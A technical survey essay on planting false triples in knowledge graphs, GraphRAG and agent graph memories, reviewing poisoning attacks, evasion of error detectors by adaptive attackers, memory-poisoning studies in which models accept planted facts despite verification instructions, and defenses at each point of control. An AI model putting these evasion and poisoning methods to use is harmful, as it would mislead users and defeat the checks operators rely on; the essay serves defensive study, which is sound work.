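Websites often copy one another. Knowledge Vault dealt with this by counting each web domain once, so two pages on the same blog that gave Obama's birthplace as Kenya would count as one source. This doesn't help if the copies are on different domains. In 2014, Dong and colleagues left better copy detection for later, and in 2015 they wrote that it still needed more work before it could handle billions of sources.

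Shared mistakes are a useful clue to copying. Accurate sources agree because they describe the same world, but two sources that give the same unusual wrong date have probably copied it. Software can use this clue only if the date has been identified as wrong and the two sources cover enough of the same facts to compare.

Invented corroboration is harder to detect, because someone who wants a false fact accepted can publish it on several sites that have little else in common. The sites may share an author but no text, and the weighting formula doesn't include authorship. It treats the sites as independent and multiplies their odds, much as NELL's formula treated phrase patterns as independent.

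One defense is to cap the combined weight of all sources without a known history. If the six sites for Scorsese count as a single source of accuracy 0.6, their odds stay at 1.5 to 1 no matter how many more sites join them. The cap also holds down the odds of true facts that only small, little-known sites report.

### Do Wikidata's references support its statements?

Wikidata is the largest open test of whether people supply good sources. Nearly three quarters of its statements have at least one reference. *RQSS* (2024), a system for scoring these references, gave every Wikidata subset it was tested on high scores for accuracy and availability, but lower scores for completeness, verifiability and objectivity.

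A statement can have a reference that doesn't support it. For example, a statement could give China as Bruce Lee's birthplace and cite a biography that says San Francisco. A task on Wikimedia Phabricator, due in 2026, is to measure each month how often statements have a reference when their relation requires one. That will show where sources are missing, but a false statement with an irrelevant link would count as complete.

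Checking whether a source supports a triple means reading the source, which Vitali and Pasqual regard as impractical by hand for large graphs. Software can do some of this work. On a labeled set of Wikidata triples and their references, a language-model checker classified 79% of the references correctly, but its F1 score averaged over the classes was only 0.57, which suggests it was much worse on the less common classes. A filter built on it could send doubtful references to a person, but I would not let it delete triples.

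### Judging the edit and the editor

Wikidata also records who made each edit, which is a form of provenance. In 2017 someone changed Bulgaria's national anthem on Wikidata to the pop song "Despacito", and iPhones then gave that answer to users who asked. A type constraint requiring the anthem to be a song would have accepted the change.

The detector of Trokhymovych and colleagues turns each edit into text, which a language model scores. A second model combines that score with facts about the editor and the edit, such as when the editor created the account. The researchers also tested each kind of evidence alone:

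| Evidence | AUC |
|---|---|
| Rule that all anonymous edits are vandalism | 0.760 |
| Editor and edit history only | 0.880 |
| Content only | 0.876 |
| Both | 0.924 |

Knowing who made an edit was about as useful as knowing what it changed, and using both worked better than using either alone. On 755 edits that an experienced editor had labeled, the combined detector scored 0.932. An earlier thesis, *Vandalism Detection in Crowdsourced Knowledge Bases*, reports an AUC of 0.991, but on different data, so the two figures are not comparable.

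These scores mostly reflect careless or obvious vandalism, because the labels come from editors' reverts. An injected triple is an insertion, and editors reverted 11% of insertions in the data, compared with 29% of changes and 35% of removals. If an established account added candidate B with a plausible reference, the account's history would count in the triple's favor and the content would look ordinary.

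Using the editor's history also harms honest newcomers. The combined detector flagged anonymous edits 4.4 times as often as registered users' edits, compared with 2.1 times for the version that used only content. Some of that difference is justified, since anonymous users vandalize more. But earlier research found that newcomers whose edits are reverted are less likely to stay.

### Trust labels in GraphRAG

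GraphRAG extracts triples from passages of text, so a system can label each passage before building the graph. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this against an attacker who could only add text to the document collection. They appended a sentence to each passage rating its trustworthiness, 3 out of 5 for questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each need several facts to answer, the attack's success rate fell from 89.2% to 45.7%.

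The other defenses measured on the same questions had much smaller effects. Rewording the question lowered the success rate by 1.5 percentage points, and letting the model use its own knowledge lowered it by 2.1.

However, Liang and colleagues assigned the labels themselves, so their result doesn't show how a system could work out which passages deserve a 3. Even with good labels, the attack succeeded on nearly half of the questions. The labels were only text that the model could ignore, and Liang and colleagues suggest also using trust scores to build the graph and rank what the system retrieves. They did not test that, nor what happens when an honest source gets a 3 or a planted passage gets a 5.

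### Errors, stolen accounts and newcomers

Trusted sources can share the same error. Vitali and Pasqual describe how doctors attributed peptic ulcers mainly to stress, lifestyle and stomach acid for much of the 20th century. In the early 1980s, researchers identified the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* as the cause. A graph that weighed sources by reputation in 1985 would probably have rejected the new claim, because it had few supporters and contradicted most textbooks.

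An attacker who takes over a source also inherits its good record. If a website has 1,000 correct facts and an intruder adds one false one, its accuracy is still 99.9%. A stolen Wikidata account keeps its age and history, so the vandalism detector's evidence about the editor would favor the attacker. For such edits, the AUC of 0.876 for content alone is therefore probably a better guide than 0.924, and may still be too high. Access control can make takeovers harder, and signed change records can make them easier to trace, but neither shows whether a fact is true.

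New sources may have too few triples to score. *Knowledge-Based Trust* could score only about 6% of the more than two billion pages in its data and 22% of the 26 million websites, because it needed at least five correctly extracted triples from each. For pages with few triples, it used their website's record, which helps an honest new page on a good site but would equally help a planted one.

Someone has to choose a starting accuracy for a source with no record. In the example with two directors, a starting value of 0.8 gives each new site odds of 4 to 1, so two new sites for Scorsese would outweigh the established source for Cameron by 16 to 9. A starting value of 0.5 gives odds of 1 to 1, so no number of new sites could change the answer. That would keep the invented sites from having any effect, but it would also ignore honest new sites until they had built up a record.

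## What can an attacker who knows the checks get past them?

If a filter gives new websites no weight, an attacker gains nothing by creating them, but may still get a false fact accepted through an account with a good record. Other filters have similar gaps, and an attacker who knows what a filter tests can choose a falsehood that passes. Researchers call this an *adaptive attacker*.

### Choosing from what a filter accepts

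Suppose a film graph has a million entities, including 300,000 people, 20,000 of whom have directed a film. A type constraint on the director of *Titanic* rejects the 700,000 entities that are not people. A rule that accepts only known directors leaves 20,000 candidates, and all but one are false. If an embedding model rejects 99% of the false candidates, about 200 still pass.

The three checks together have a recall of 99.98% on a test set of random corruptions, but an attacker has no reason to choose falsehoods at random. An attacker who can run the same checks, or good copies of them, can try candidates until one passes, so the recall against that attacker is zero.

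The false triple also has to serve the attacker's goal. If the attacker only wants a wrong answer about *Titanic*, any of the 200 will do. If the attacker wants to credit one particular person, there is only one candidate, and the filter may well reject it. The attacker might then have to add other false triples to make that person look like a director, and the filter could catch any of those too.

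Link prediction helps both the attacker and the defender, because an embedding filter rejects triples based on the same distance that ranks candidate directors. The filter is therefore least likely to reject the top-ranked candidates, as the tests on link-predicted errors suggested.

### Attacks on embedding models

Early studies of planted triples tested whether adding a few could change an embedding model's predictions, but they did not test filters. The studies differed in how believable the added triples had to be.

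Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) describe *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* as the first study of its kind. They tried to make 100 true facts look less plausible by changing a few triples for each. Adding eight triples per fact to FB15K lowered the share of these facts that TransE ranked in its top ten from 49% to 42%, while random changes lowered it to 46%. On WN18, which has fewer triples per entity, six additions per fact lowered it from 70% to 53%. The attacker was limited mainly in the number of changes and could use any relation to link to any entity, so a type constraint might have caught many of the additions.

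*Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) set stricter limits on the attacker, who could only add triples near the target, using existing entities. The attacker could not add the false fact itself, so the added triples had to lead the model to infer it. The most successful method added triples with the two entities in reverse order, because many models give (A, relation, B) and (B, relation, A) similar scores. It lowered the mean reciprocal rank of the targeted facts (the average of 1 divided by the correct entity's rank) by 33–36% on WN18RR and 16–25% on FB15k-237.

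Reversing a triple for a relation like directedBy would put a person at the head and a film at the tail, so domain and range constraints would both reject the result, but a reversed triple for a symmetric relation like spouse would conform. Attacks that used inverse relations or chains of relations don't necessarily violate these constraints, but on FB15k-237 they did about as well as random additions. A simple schema could often have stopped reversal, the most effective attack in the study.

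*On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents ROAR, an attack in which each added fact must connect two categories that its relation already connects in the graph. The added facts would therefore pass a check that only looks for new category pairs. The attack targeted systems that answer questions with several conditions, such as how to stop malware that targets a certain program and launches a certain kind of attack. The attacker knew 50% or 70% of the graph's facts and the general type of model, but not its details.

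Just by adding facts, the attacker got a chosen answer into the top five for 55% of the targeted questions about software vulnerabilities, up from 5%. For questions about medical treatments, the share rose from 10% to 86%. On Freebase it rose from 0% to 62%, even though the chosen answer was absurd (*The Communist Manifesto*, for questions about the Doctor of Medicine degree). Answers to other questions got only slightly worse, so a routine quality check would probably not have revealed the attack.

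*MaSS* (2023) criticizes earlier attacks for assuming full access to the model and ignoring the meaning of the added facts. Its attack adds a path of triples from which the model infers a false fact. If the attacker can't see the model, the success rate depends on how plausible the triples on the path are. This is a problem for embedding filters, because the attacker doesn't have to make the triples less plausible to make the attack work. However, the abstract uses "stealthy" to mean that the model still works normally on other questions, not that the triples get past a detector.

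| Attack | Limits on the added triples | Checks they might still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A small number per target | Types |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Few, near the target, no new entities | Types, unless the relation is symmetric |
| Xi and colleagues | Few, with categories that fit the relation | Limits on the number of values, outside sources |
| *MaSS* | Semantic constraints, normal predictions elsewhere | Outside sources |

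### Wrong answers from KG-RAG

Zhao and colleagues tested planted triples on four systems that answer questions from a graph. They added at most 20 triples per question to extracts of Freebase that averaged about 4,200 triples. The false answers were meant to have the right type. For comparison, they added 20 triples with a randomly replaced entity.

The table shows results on WebQSP. F1 measures the quality of the systems' answers, and the last column shows how often a system's first answer was a planted one.

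| System | F1, clean graph | F1, random additions | F1, planted triples | Planted answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70% | 67% | 38% | 43% |
| SubgraphRAG | 67% | 66% | 50% | 19% |
| GCR | 71% | 70% | 64% | 14% |
| G-retriever | 52% | 52% | 46% | 15% |

Adding random triples did little damage, so most of the harm came from how the attacker chose them. On CWQ, a harder set of questions, planted triples lowered F1 by 10% to 34% in the three systems tested.

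The systems retrieved at least one planted triple for over 90% of the attacked questions, but the language models did not always use them. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG gave a planted answer for only about half of the questions where it had retrieved one. The model's own knowledge is still a weak defense. When GPT-4 wrote the answers from RoG's retrieved triples, F1 fell from 61% to 37%.

Zhao and colleagues did not run any detector, but one of their examples suggests what different checks would have caught. The question asks which languages people speak in the country that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government post. The planted triples listed Portuguese, French, German and Dutch as official languages of Chile, and RoG answered Italian, German, French and Spanish. The triples pass a type check because all four are languages, and a limit of one value doesn't help because countries can have several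 official languages. But a language model would probably reject Dutch from memory, and a reviewer might notice four new official languages added at once.

When the graph had too few suitable paths to a false answer, the software planted triples that linked to that answer through an entity picked at random. A type constraint would probably have rejected many of those links.

### AURA: planting falsehoods in one's own graph

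The most direct test of error detectors comes from AURA, a defense against theft described in *Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026). AURA fills a company's private graph with plausible false triples. Every entity and link carries an encrypted tag, and the owner's software uses a secret key to remove the false ones after retrieval. A thief without the key gets wrong answers. The thief's attempts to clean the stolen copy therefore test error detectors on triples designed to escape them.

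AURA plants two kinds of falsehood. A link-prediction model proposes false links between existing entities, such as (Titanic, directedBy, Martin Scorsese). A language model proposes fake entities, which take on the links of real ones. For example, "Sinking of the Lusitania" becomes a film by James Cameron. AURA then keeps the candidates that change a question-answering system's answers the most.

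The researchers tested detection on MetaQA, a set of questions about films with its own knowledge graph. After they planted 252,145 false triples in the graph, GPT-4o failed on 94.7% of the questions it had answered correctly from the clean graph. Of these failures, 57% mixed the right fact with false ones, 25% were entirely wrong, and 19% were refusals to answer.

| Detector | What it looks for | Planted triples caught |
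|---|---|---|
| ODDBALL | Unusual link statistics, such as an entity's number of links | 4.1% |
| Node2Vec check | Entities that do not fit each other's surroundings | 3.3% |
| SEKA | Unusual combinations of paths and other features | 5.5% |
| TransE, trained on the clean graph | Long distances | 19.8% |

The TransE result is meant as a worst case for AURA, because a thief would not have the clean graph. After TransE removed a fifth of the planted triples, the system still failed on 82.3% of the questions.

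Planting only one kind of falsehood worked much less well. ODDBALL caught 20.7% of the triples when the language model generated all of them, and the Node2Vec check caught 28.7% when the link-prediction model generated them all. The stronger detectors, SEKA and TransE, caught up to 39.8% of the triples from a single method.

It is hard to explain why the mixture did so much better than its parts. If each kind of planted triple were as easy to catch in the mixture as alone, ODDBALL's 4.1% would mean that at least 80% of the planted triples came from link prediction, while the Node2Vec check's 3.3% would mean that at most 12% did. These can't both be true, so the detectors must have behaved differently on the mixed graph. The paper doesn't explain why, and the low rates may depend on details such as where the researchers set the thresholds.

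### How far the AURA result carries

MetaQA's original graph has 134,741 triples, so after planting, about 65% of the graph was false. ODDBALL and SEKA look for what is unusual, which assumes that errors are rare. When most triples are false, a detector that learns from the graph may treat the false ones as normal. An attacker who plants ten triples in a large, accurate graph doesn't have this advantage, so the low detection rates may not carry over to small attacks. In a small attack, though, nearly all flags would be false alarms.

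The paper also doesn't report how many true triples the detectors flagged, so the detection rates are hard to interpret. SEKA's 5.5% is about 13,900 planted triples. If SEKA flagged 14,000 triples in all, nearly every flag was correct, and a looser threshold would probably have caught many more. If it flagged 21,300, it did no better than picking triples at random. TransE's rate is hard to interpret for the same reason, since a looser threshold could have removed many more planted triples along with more true ones.

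Another problem with TransE's result is that a model trained on the clean graph has no vector for an entity added later, and the description of the test omits how it scored triples about the fake entities. A thief who has the clean graph could simply delete every entity that isn't in it.

The researchers did not try a schema validator, a language model or an outside source. In one of the paper's examples, a question about the film *Addicted* retrieves three release years (1997, 1999 and 2014) from the doctored graph. A validator that allows only one release year per film would flag this. A search for pairs of entities with nearly identical links might also expose the fake entities, because they copy their links from real ones.

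Wang and colleagues argue that a thief with enough experts to clean the graph could have had them build one instead. That argument is reasonable for human experts, but language models are much cheaper. At the price that Ma and colleagues reported for SHARP, checking all 386,886 triples would cost about $2,300 to $4,300. Checking with a language model would probably work well for films, but less well for the private drug research that AURA is meant to protect.

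A thief also knows less than the graph's operator. The operator can see who added each triple and when, whereas a thief sees the same kind of tag on AURA's true and false triples. But AURA did not test its false triples against these four detectors when choosing them. An attacker who did could discard any that a detector flags, and would presumably evade detection more often.

AURA is therefore good evidence that structural and embedding detectors, used alone, can miss most planted triples when whoever planted them controls the whole graph. It is much weaker evidence about how well an operator could catch a handful of false triples by combining several kinds of check.

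### What each extra check costs the attacker

One reply to the argument about accepted falsehoods is to add checks. In the example with 200 false directors, suppose a language model with web search rejects 98% of them, whatever their embedding score, leaving four. If the filter also holds any second director for human review, none of the four gets through while Cameron's triple is in the graph.

For some facts, an attacker can't get any false value past the checks. If a graph already lists 1997 as the release year of *Titanic* and holds any second value for review, it will hold every false year, along with any true correction.

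The attacker can switch to another target, such as a little-known film with no recorded director, where a one-value limit and a web search help little. Hundreds of false directors might still pass. The extra checks give the least protection to obscure facts, which are the ones KG-RAG users most depend on the graph for.

The calculation also assumes that the checks make independent mistakes, but AURA's results show that their catches can overlap heavily. ODDBALL caught 10,352 planted triples and the Node2Vec check caught 8,321, with 4,749 caught by both. If their catches had been independent, the overlap would have been about 340. Adding the second detector raised the total caught only from 10,352 to 13,924, or from 4.1% to 5.5%. Both detectors work from the graph's links, so a check that uses the schema, the edit history or outside documents would probably add more.

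A few experiments give a rough idea of how much harder a check makes an attack. Zhang and colleagues considered a defender who inspects only the facts about the targeted entities. Their attacker avoided inspection by changing facts about neighboring entities. On FB15K, this took 60 additions per target instead of eight, and lowered TransE's top-ten rate only from 49% to 47%. On WN18, it took 20 instead of six, and lowered the rate from 70% to 67%. Even this simple inspection would have forced the attacker to add several times as many triples for a much smaller effect than changing the targets' own facts.

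Attacks are also less effective when the attacker doesn't know the system. When Xi and colleagues planned their attack with a different type of model from the target's, added facts raised the success rate by 14 percentage points instead of 50 on vulnerability questions, and by 50 points instead of 76 for medical treatments. The attack also became much weaker when the attacker knew less than about 30–50% of the graph. Keeping the filter's model and part of the graph private therefore makes an attack harder, but the medical result shows that it doesn't guarantee protection.

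Xi and colleagues also tested a filter against their own attack, removing the facts that scored lowest on the same measure the attacker had used to choose facts. Removing 30% of the graph instead of 10% lowered the attacker's success rate on vulnerability questions by 23 percentage points. It also lowered the share of other questions with a correct answer in the top five by about as much, from 93% to 72%. In the vulnerability graph, 30% is about 300,000 facts, while the strongest version of the attack, which also tampers with the questions, needed only 50 to 100 added facts.

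The filter may have worked only because the attacker scored facts on a copy of the system after adjusting its vectors toward the false answer. Facts that fit the adjusted vectors may not fit the real ones. An attacker who knew the filter's threshold could leave out the facts most likely to fall below it, but the experiment did not include that step.

None of these studies told an attacker which schema, embedding, language-model and source checks were used together, then measured the most harm a false fact could do after passing them all. They therefore don't show how hard it is to evade several checks at once.

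## Where in a retrieval system can false triples be stopped?

An attacker has a harder task when several checks use different evidence, and the evidence a check can use depends on where in the system it runs. Candidate B, the false triple (Titanic, directedBy, Martin Scorsese), has to get past five points before it can become a false answer:

1. Access control decides who may write to the graph.
2. A write check inspects the triple as it enters.
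3. Periodic cleaning searches the whole graph for errors.
4. A retrieval check inspects the few triples selected for a question.
5. The language model decides whether to rely on the triple.

### Who may write

Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle Poisoning*, studied a graph of about 42 million nodes that describes a company's software, including which functions call which. AI agents query it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. In the main scenario, the graph contained a planted entry for a function that cleans user input before it reaches a database, but no such function exists in the code. The researchers asked nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whether the code was protected against SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in user input.

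Each model had 30 trials with yes-or-no questions. One trial timed out, and in the other 269 the models accepted the planted function as real protection. When the researchers asked three of the models for an open-ended analysis of the same code, the rate fell to 3%, 7% and 55%. The models mostly hedged in these analyses instead of giving a verdict, so the drop doesn't mean they detected the fake.

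The agents queried the graph through a shared database session that also allowed writing, so anyone who could ask a question could also change the facts used to answer it. Making these sessions read-only prevents this. It usually takes one configuration change, works with any model and rejects no true facts. But it doesn't stop false triples that arrive through extraction software or an administrator's account.

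Read-only access is also impossible where agents are supposed to write to the graph. Many agents now keep a *graph memory*, a graph that software builds from their conversations and tool results, and sometimes several users share one.

### Conflicts at the moment of writing

Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *ShadowMerge* that such memories can store two conflicting values for the same entity and relation without resolving the conflict. An ordinary user's message could therefore add a false value beside the true one, and the system would later retrieve both for another user. In tests on Mem0, a widely used memory system, the false value determined the answer to 93.8% of the targeted questions on average. Answers to unrelated questions stayed almost as accurate as before.

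The researchers tested one defense, which reworded each incoming message before storage. The attack's success rate was 91.3% with and without it, because rewording a claim leaves its entity, relation and value intact. They also suggest, but did not test, recording the source of each link, limiting who may change which relations, resolving conflicts and restricting what other users can see.

Several newer systems handle conflicts when a triple arrives. *WorldDB* (2026) sends every new link through a program for that type of link, which can reject it, mark an older fact as no longer valid or record a contradiction. *Quipu* (2026) checks its policies before it commits a change and logs each refusal with the name of the writer, so an operator can see repeated attempts. In *From Extraction to Governed Memory*, specialized language-model reviewers control what enters their assigned parts of the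 graph.

These systems still need a rule for handling conflicting values. *post-graph-rag* (2026) prefers the later document for relations that its operators have declared exclusive. Like the newest-value rule described earlier, this allows a false later document to retire the true fact. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) warns against always preferring the newest value, since it may be an update, a correction, or a fact that holds in a different context. *MELD* (2026) links the two claims as contradictory and does not choose between them.

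Software also has to recognize conflicts. *Shape-Aware Three-Way Merge for RDF Knowledge Graphs* (2026) considers two people who edit copies of a graph and then merge them with tools made for program code. These tools report a conflict when the editors add unrelated facts on neighboring lines, but not when they add different values for a relation that allows only one. The paper's method merges the graph as a set of triples, so the order of lines can't create a false conflict, and uses the graph's SHACL shapes to decide which values conflict.

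A write check can also try to judge whether a new triple deserves trust. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, built one for a memory shared by debating agents. Their check multiplies the writer's credibility by a score for how well the triple fits the graph, and lowers the result if the triple contradicts a stored one. It accepts the triple if the final score is at least the median score of triples accepted earlier.

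The check rejected none of 122 planted contradictions, and only three after the researchers repaired it three times. The planted triples always used entities that were already in the graph, whereas only 53% of the correct answers did. The check gave higher scores to triples with familiar entities, so it scored a planted triple above a true one that mentioned a new entity. In a film graph, it would score candidate B above a true triple about a first-time director.

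Turning the check on lowered the F1 score of the answers by 0.075 and raised the number of successful attacks from seven to nine out of 122. The check rejected three new triples and marked older facts as outdated 123 times, and some of those older facts were true. Khan and colleagues conclude that a check should compare a new value with the stored value it would compete with, instead of measuring each triple against a general threshold.

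Some systems run this comparison after the write. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the median write took 1.8 seconds, and the software marked contradictions about six seconds later. A query in between could retrieve the new value without a warning. The system detected 98 of 200 contradictions, and a separate duplicate check kept the other pairs from reaching the detector. Such a check could also reject a true correction.

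### Cleaning the stored graph

Periodic cleaning has more time and covers the whole graph, so it can use mined rules and embedding models that are too slow to retrain for every write. However, it leaves false triples in use for longer. With weekly cleaning, a false triple added at a random time stays in use for three and a half days on average, even if the next run catches it.

The results also need review. *FactNet* (2026), a graph of more than a billion facts, marks possible conflicts for review. Its builders checked 500 of them and found that, for dates and quantities, the two entries often differed only in level of detail, such as a year and a full date. Converting both entries to the same level of detail first would remove many of the false alarms.

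Cleaning can also involve comparing the graph with an earlier copy. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave models the current data and a copy from before the attack. The models treated the planted function as suspicious because it was new. But when the attacker instead changed the properties of a real function, the three models still accepted the false claim in 97% to 100% of trials. Properties change often in software development, so the change looked normal.

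The researchers suggest, but did not test, checking each change to the graph against a linked system. For example, if the graph now lists a function as secure, there should be a matching change in the source code. The same check would apply to a film graph, where a new director should match a change in the film's official credits.

### Checking what the system retrieved

A retrieval check can use the question, which is unavailable to the earlier checks, and has only a few triples to examine. At the price reported for SHARP, the fact-checking agent described earlier, checking 20 triples would cost between $0.12 and $0.22 per question. The user would also have to wait for the agent, which can take ten turns.

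HoG-GRAG, a 2026 system, splits a question into hops, looks for inconsistencies at each hop and repairs the selected subgraph. The earlier question about the birthplace of *Titanic*'s director needs two hops. With candidate B in the graph, a check at the first hop finds two directors. A check on the final answer alone would find two cities, Kapuskasing and New York, but not where the problem began.

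Like other consistency checks, this helps only if something in the subgraph contradicts the false triple. Otherwise, repair needs a source outside the subgraph.

When the subgraph does contain a conflict, the system can choose one value or pass the competing values to the model. Khan and colleagues tested this choice with three debating agents and a judge. The agents received either only the highest-ranked value or all the competing values, with each one's writer, trust score and amount of supporting evidence, and whether a newer value had replaced it. The planted values were dated 30 days later than the true ones, so a preference for recent facts favored them.

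Showing the agents the conflict cut successful attacks from 22 to 7 out of 122 and raised the F1 score of the answers from 0.116 to 0.456, at nearly the same cost. The agents had evidence about each claim, unlike a model that is given two directors and nothing to show which is wrong. The planted values always contradicted a stored true value, so the result doesn't apply to false triples that don't conflict with a stored true one.

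The effect also depended on how much the system retrieved. At first, it considered at most 40 links per question, which included only 12 of the 51 planted contradictions. Raising the limit to 200 links brought in 40 of them. With the lower limit, showing the conflict reduced successful attacks only from five to three out of 51, a change small enough to be chance. A false triple that retrieval misses does no harm for that question, but it stays in the graph and may be retrieved for another.

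A repeat on Wikipedia paragraphs found changes in the same direction but was inconclusive about attacks, which fell from three to two out of 67. The graph also supplied evidence poorly in these tests. On one set of questions, answers scored 0.15 when the agents used the graph and 0.50 when they read the whole conversation, which took about 13 times as many tokens.

### When the false link never reaches the model

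All of these retrieval checks examine the triples the system selected. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, found that an untrusted link can affect an answer without being selected. Some systems choose passages with a version of PageRank. They start a random walk at the entities in the question, follow links through the graph, and select the passages where the walk spends the most time. An added link diverts part of the walk, so a less relevant passage can replace a relevant one even if every selected passage is genuine and comes from a trusted source.

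A filter that checks the source of each selected passage does not catch false links. In a test with an agent that made transfers on a ledger, these links misdirected 28 transfers in 499 actions, and a source check on the retrieved records allowed all 28.

The researchers' defense, AuthSelect, reruns the selection without links from unauthenticated writers and rejects the original result if the two differ. This prevented all 28 transfers, blocked no legitimate actions and added 2–3% to the response time. It relies on correct labels for who wrote each link, so it can't stop a trusted account from adding a false one. Systems that select passages by comparing their text with the question, without using the graph's links, don't have this weakness.

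### The model that answers

A model may still reject a false triple that passes every earlier check. In tests by Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, models rarely accepted planted examples of obviously insecure code (0–20% of trials), because they could recognize bad code without the graph. But they had no independent way to tell whether a particular function existed.

Instructing the models to verify all tool results or to treat outside data as possibly compromised did not help. They acknowledged the instruction in their reasoning and then accepted the planted data.

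Asking a model to reconsider its answer worked only if the question identified the threat. When asked whether an attacker might have planted the specific function, the three models changed their assessment in 97% to 100% of trials, but a defender who already knows which entry to ask about has little need for the model. When asked more generally to look for unreliable evidence, the models raised concerns in 73% to 100% of trials with planted data and in the same share of trials with clean data.

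A second source of evidence worked much better. When three models could search the source code as well as the graph, the search showed that the planted function did not exist. The share of trials in which the models still trusted the graph fell from 100% to zero for two models and to 25% for the third. These results come from only eight to ten valid trials per model, in a case where the search gave a clear negative answer.

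Weaker evidence had less effect. When the second source was a list of work items that didn't mention the function, a model discounted the omission because not all code changes appear in such lists. For a film's director, an official credits database would be a strong second source, while a magazine article that doesn't name the director would be a weak one. An attacker could try to corrupt both sources, but changing source code usually requires another person's approval.

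The alternative to giving the model more evidence is to train it to cope with a bad graph. *DMI-RAG* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026), a poster from the group behind AuthSelect, trains a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers, one based on a clean graph and one on a corrupted graph, to prefer the first. A second training objective teaches it to tell harmless changes in a subgraph from harmful ones. Another model supplies the corruptions and makes them more confusing as training continues.

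The table shows the share of questions that models answered exactly right in HotpotQA, which draws on Wikipedia. The last two columns show results after the researchers altered 30% of the graph by adding links, deleting links and changing relations in equal shares. ATM is the best of the five earlier methods for training or running a more robust model.

| Method | Clean graph | 30% altered | Relative drop |
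|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.2% | 19.5% | 49.0% |
| ATM | 43.1% | 30.2% | 29.9% |
| DMI-RAG | 46.2% | 39.8% | 13.9% |

Unlike a filter, this method deletes no true triples. But training took three or four rounds of about 13 hours each on 16 graphics processors, and responses took 38% longer. The comparison included none of the graph error detectors described earlier, so it doesn't show whether hardening works better than filtering. It also measured average accuracy in a badly damaged graph, whereas an attacker may plant only a few triples about one subject.

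The researchers also tested the defense against three attackers who knew how it worked. They report that it held up, but they give detection rates for these tests, not answer accuracy. A model that learns to discount false facts in its graph may also discount true updates. HotpotQA can't show how serious this problem is, because its questions concern facts that were on Wikipedia years before the test.

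### Comparing the points of control

| Point of control | What it can see | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write access | The account asking to write | Little, if agents only need to read | False triples from trusted accounts and extraction software |
| Write check | The new triple, its writer and any stored rival | Slower writes, or a short gap if it runs afterward | Plausible triples with no stored rival |
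| Periodic cleaning | The whole graph and its history | Computing time and human review | False triples used between runs, and changes that look routine |
| Retrieval check | The question and the selected triples | A delay on every question | Links that changed the selection, and conflicts with triples it didn't retrieve |
| Answering model | The question, the selected triples, its training and its tools | Extra training or extra searches | False facts that neither its training nor its tools can contradict |

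Several of these would probably stop candidate B, but a planted director for a little-known film would get past most of them. The remaining protection would come from knowing who added the triple and from checking it against a second source that the same person can't edit. Operators should therefore prioritize these two if their graph holds facts that aren't public anywhere else.

Operators also need to know where the system failed, and correct answers can hide a failure. In *TRIAGE*, TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026) propose measuring extraction, the stored graph and retrieval separately. In their small trial, a capable model could answer from memory when retrieval missed the necessary evidence. An operator may therefore learn of planted triples only when one concerns a fact the model doesn't know.

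## Are planted falsehoods easier to catch in a graph than in free text?

Much of what a GraphRAG system stores begins as ordinary text, so an operator can look for planted falsehoods in both the documents and the graph. Suppose someone publishes a web page that credits Martin Scorsese with directing *Titanic*, and extraction software turns the claim into candidate B, (Titanic, directedBy, Martin Scorsese). The page and the triple each contain clues that the other lacks.

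### What a fixed form makes easier

A page can word the false claim in many ways, such as "Scorsese's *Titanic*" or "the film about the sinking ship that Scorsese made after *Casino*". If the extraction software reads both correctly and uses the same name for the relation, both become candidate B. A single query then returns every director the graph lists for *Titanic*, including James Cameron, and the conflict is easy to see. In text, a checker first has to find the two passages that disagree. A collection of 10,000 passages contains about 50 million pairs, so the checker depends on search to retrieve the right one.

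Software can also detect some impossible triples. A validator can reject candidate A, (Titanic, directedBy, Paris), without information about who directed the film. Rejecting a sentence with the same claim requires a language model, which might mistake Paris for a person's name.

Repeating a claim can also have less influence in a graph. If an attacker puts the same claim on five pages, a plain RAG system that retrieves ten passages may give the model all five copies, whereas a graph can store the claim as one triple with five sources.

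Extraction also drops text that states no facts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *KEPo* that hidden commands to a model contain no meaningful entities or relations, so they don't enter the graph. This helps against planted instructions but not planted facts.

A system can get these benefits while still answering from the original passages. An operator could extract triples from a document collection only to search them for conflicts.

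### What conversion throws away

A humor site might write that in a parallel universe, Scorsese directed *Titanic*. A reader can tell from "in a parallel universe" that the claim is a joke. If the extraction software drops that phrase, the resulting triple looks like one taken from the film's credits. The triple also omits the page's date, publisher and writing style unless the software records them separately.

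Independent security researcher Ramona Truta argued for this side at a November 2026 conference held by Neo4j, which makes graph databases. According to the session description of *Structure Is Not Security* (Truta, 2026), attackers exploit structure, and validating it gives "false assurance". The talk traced an attack on an agent's graph memory that ended with the agent acting on planted knowledge. Truta concluded that the database is the wrong place for the defense. The description gives no measurements, but the argument is worth taking seriously because extraction software writes every claim it accepts, including Candidate B, in the form the graph requires. A validator that runs afterward therefore mostly tests the software's formatting.

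An attacker can also use the schema to learn what a valid fact looks like. This helps little with directedBy, because anyone planting a believable false credit would name a film director anyway. It helps more in a technical graph, where an outsider might not know which classes of protein or machine part a relation can connect.

Losing a page's source matters more than losing its writing style. Detectors that look for odd writing caught very few planted passages in the studies below, presumably because language models write fluent falsehoods. Credibility labels on the passages, however, roughly halved the success rate of one attack on GraphRAG.

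### Attacks made for plain text

Building a graph makes some attacks less effective. In one comparison by Liang and colleagues, an attack designed for plain RAG succeeded 88.4% of the time against plain RAG and 57.6% against a system that first built a graph.

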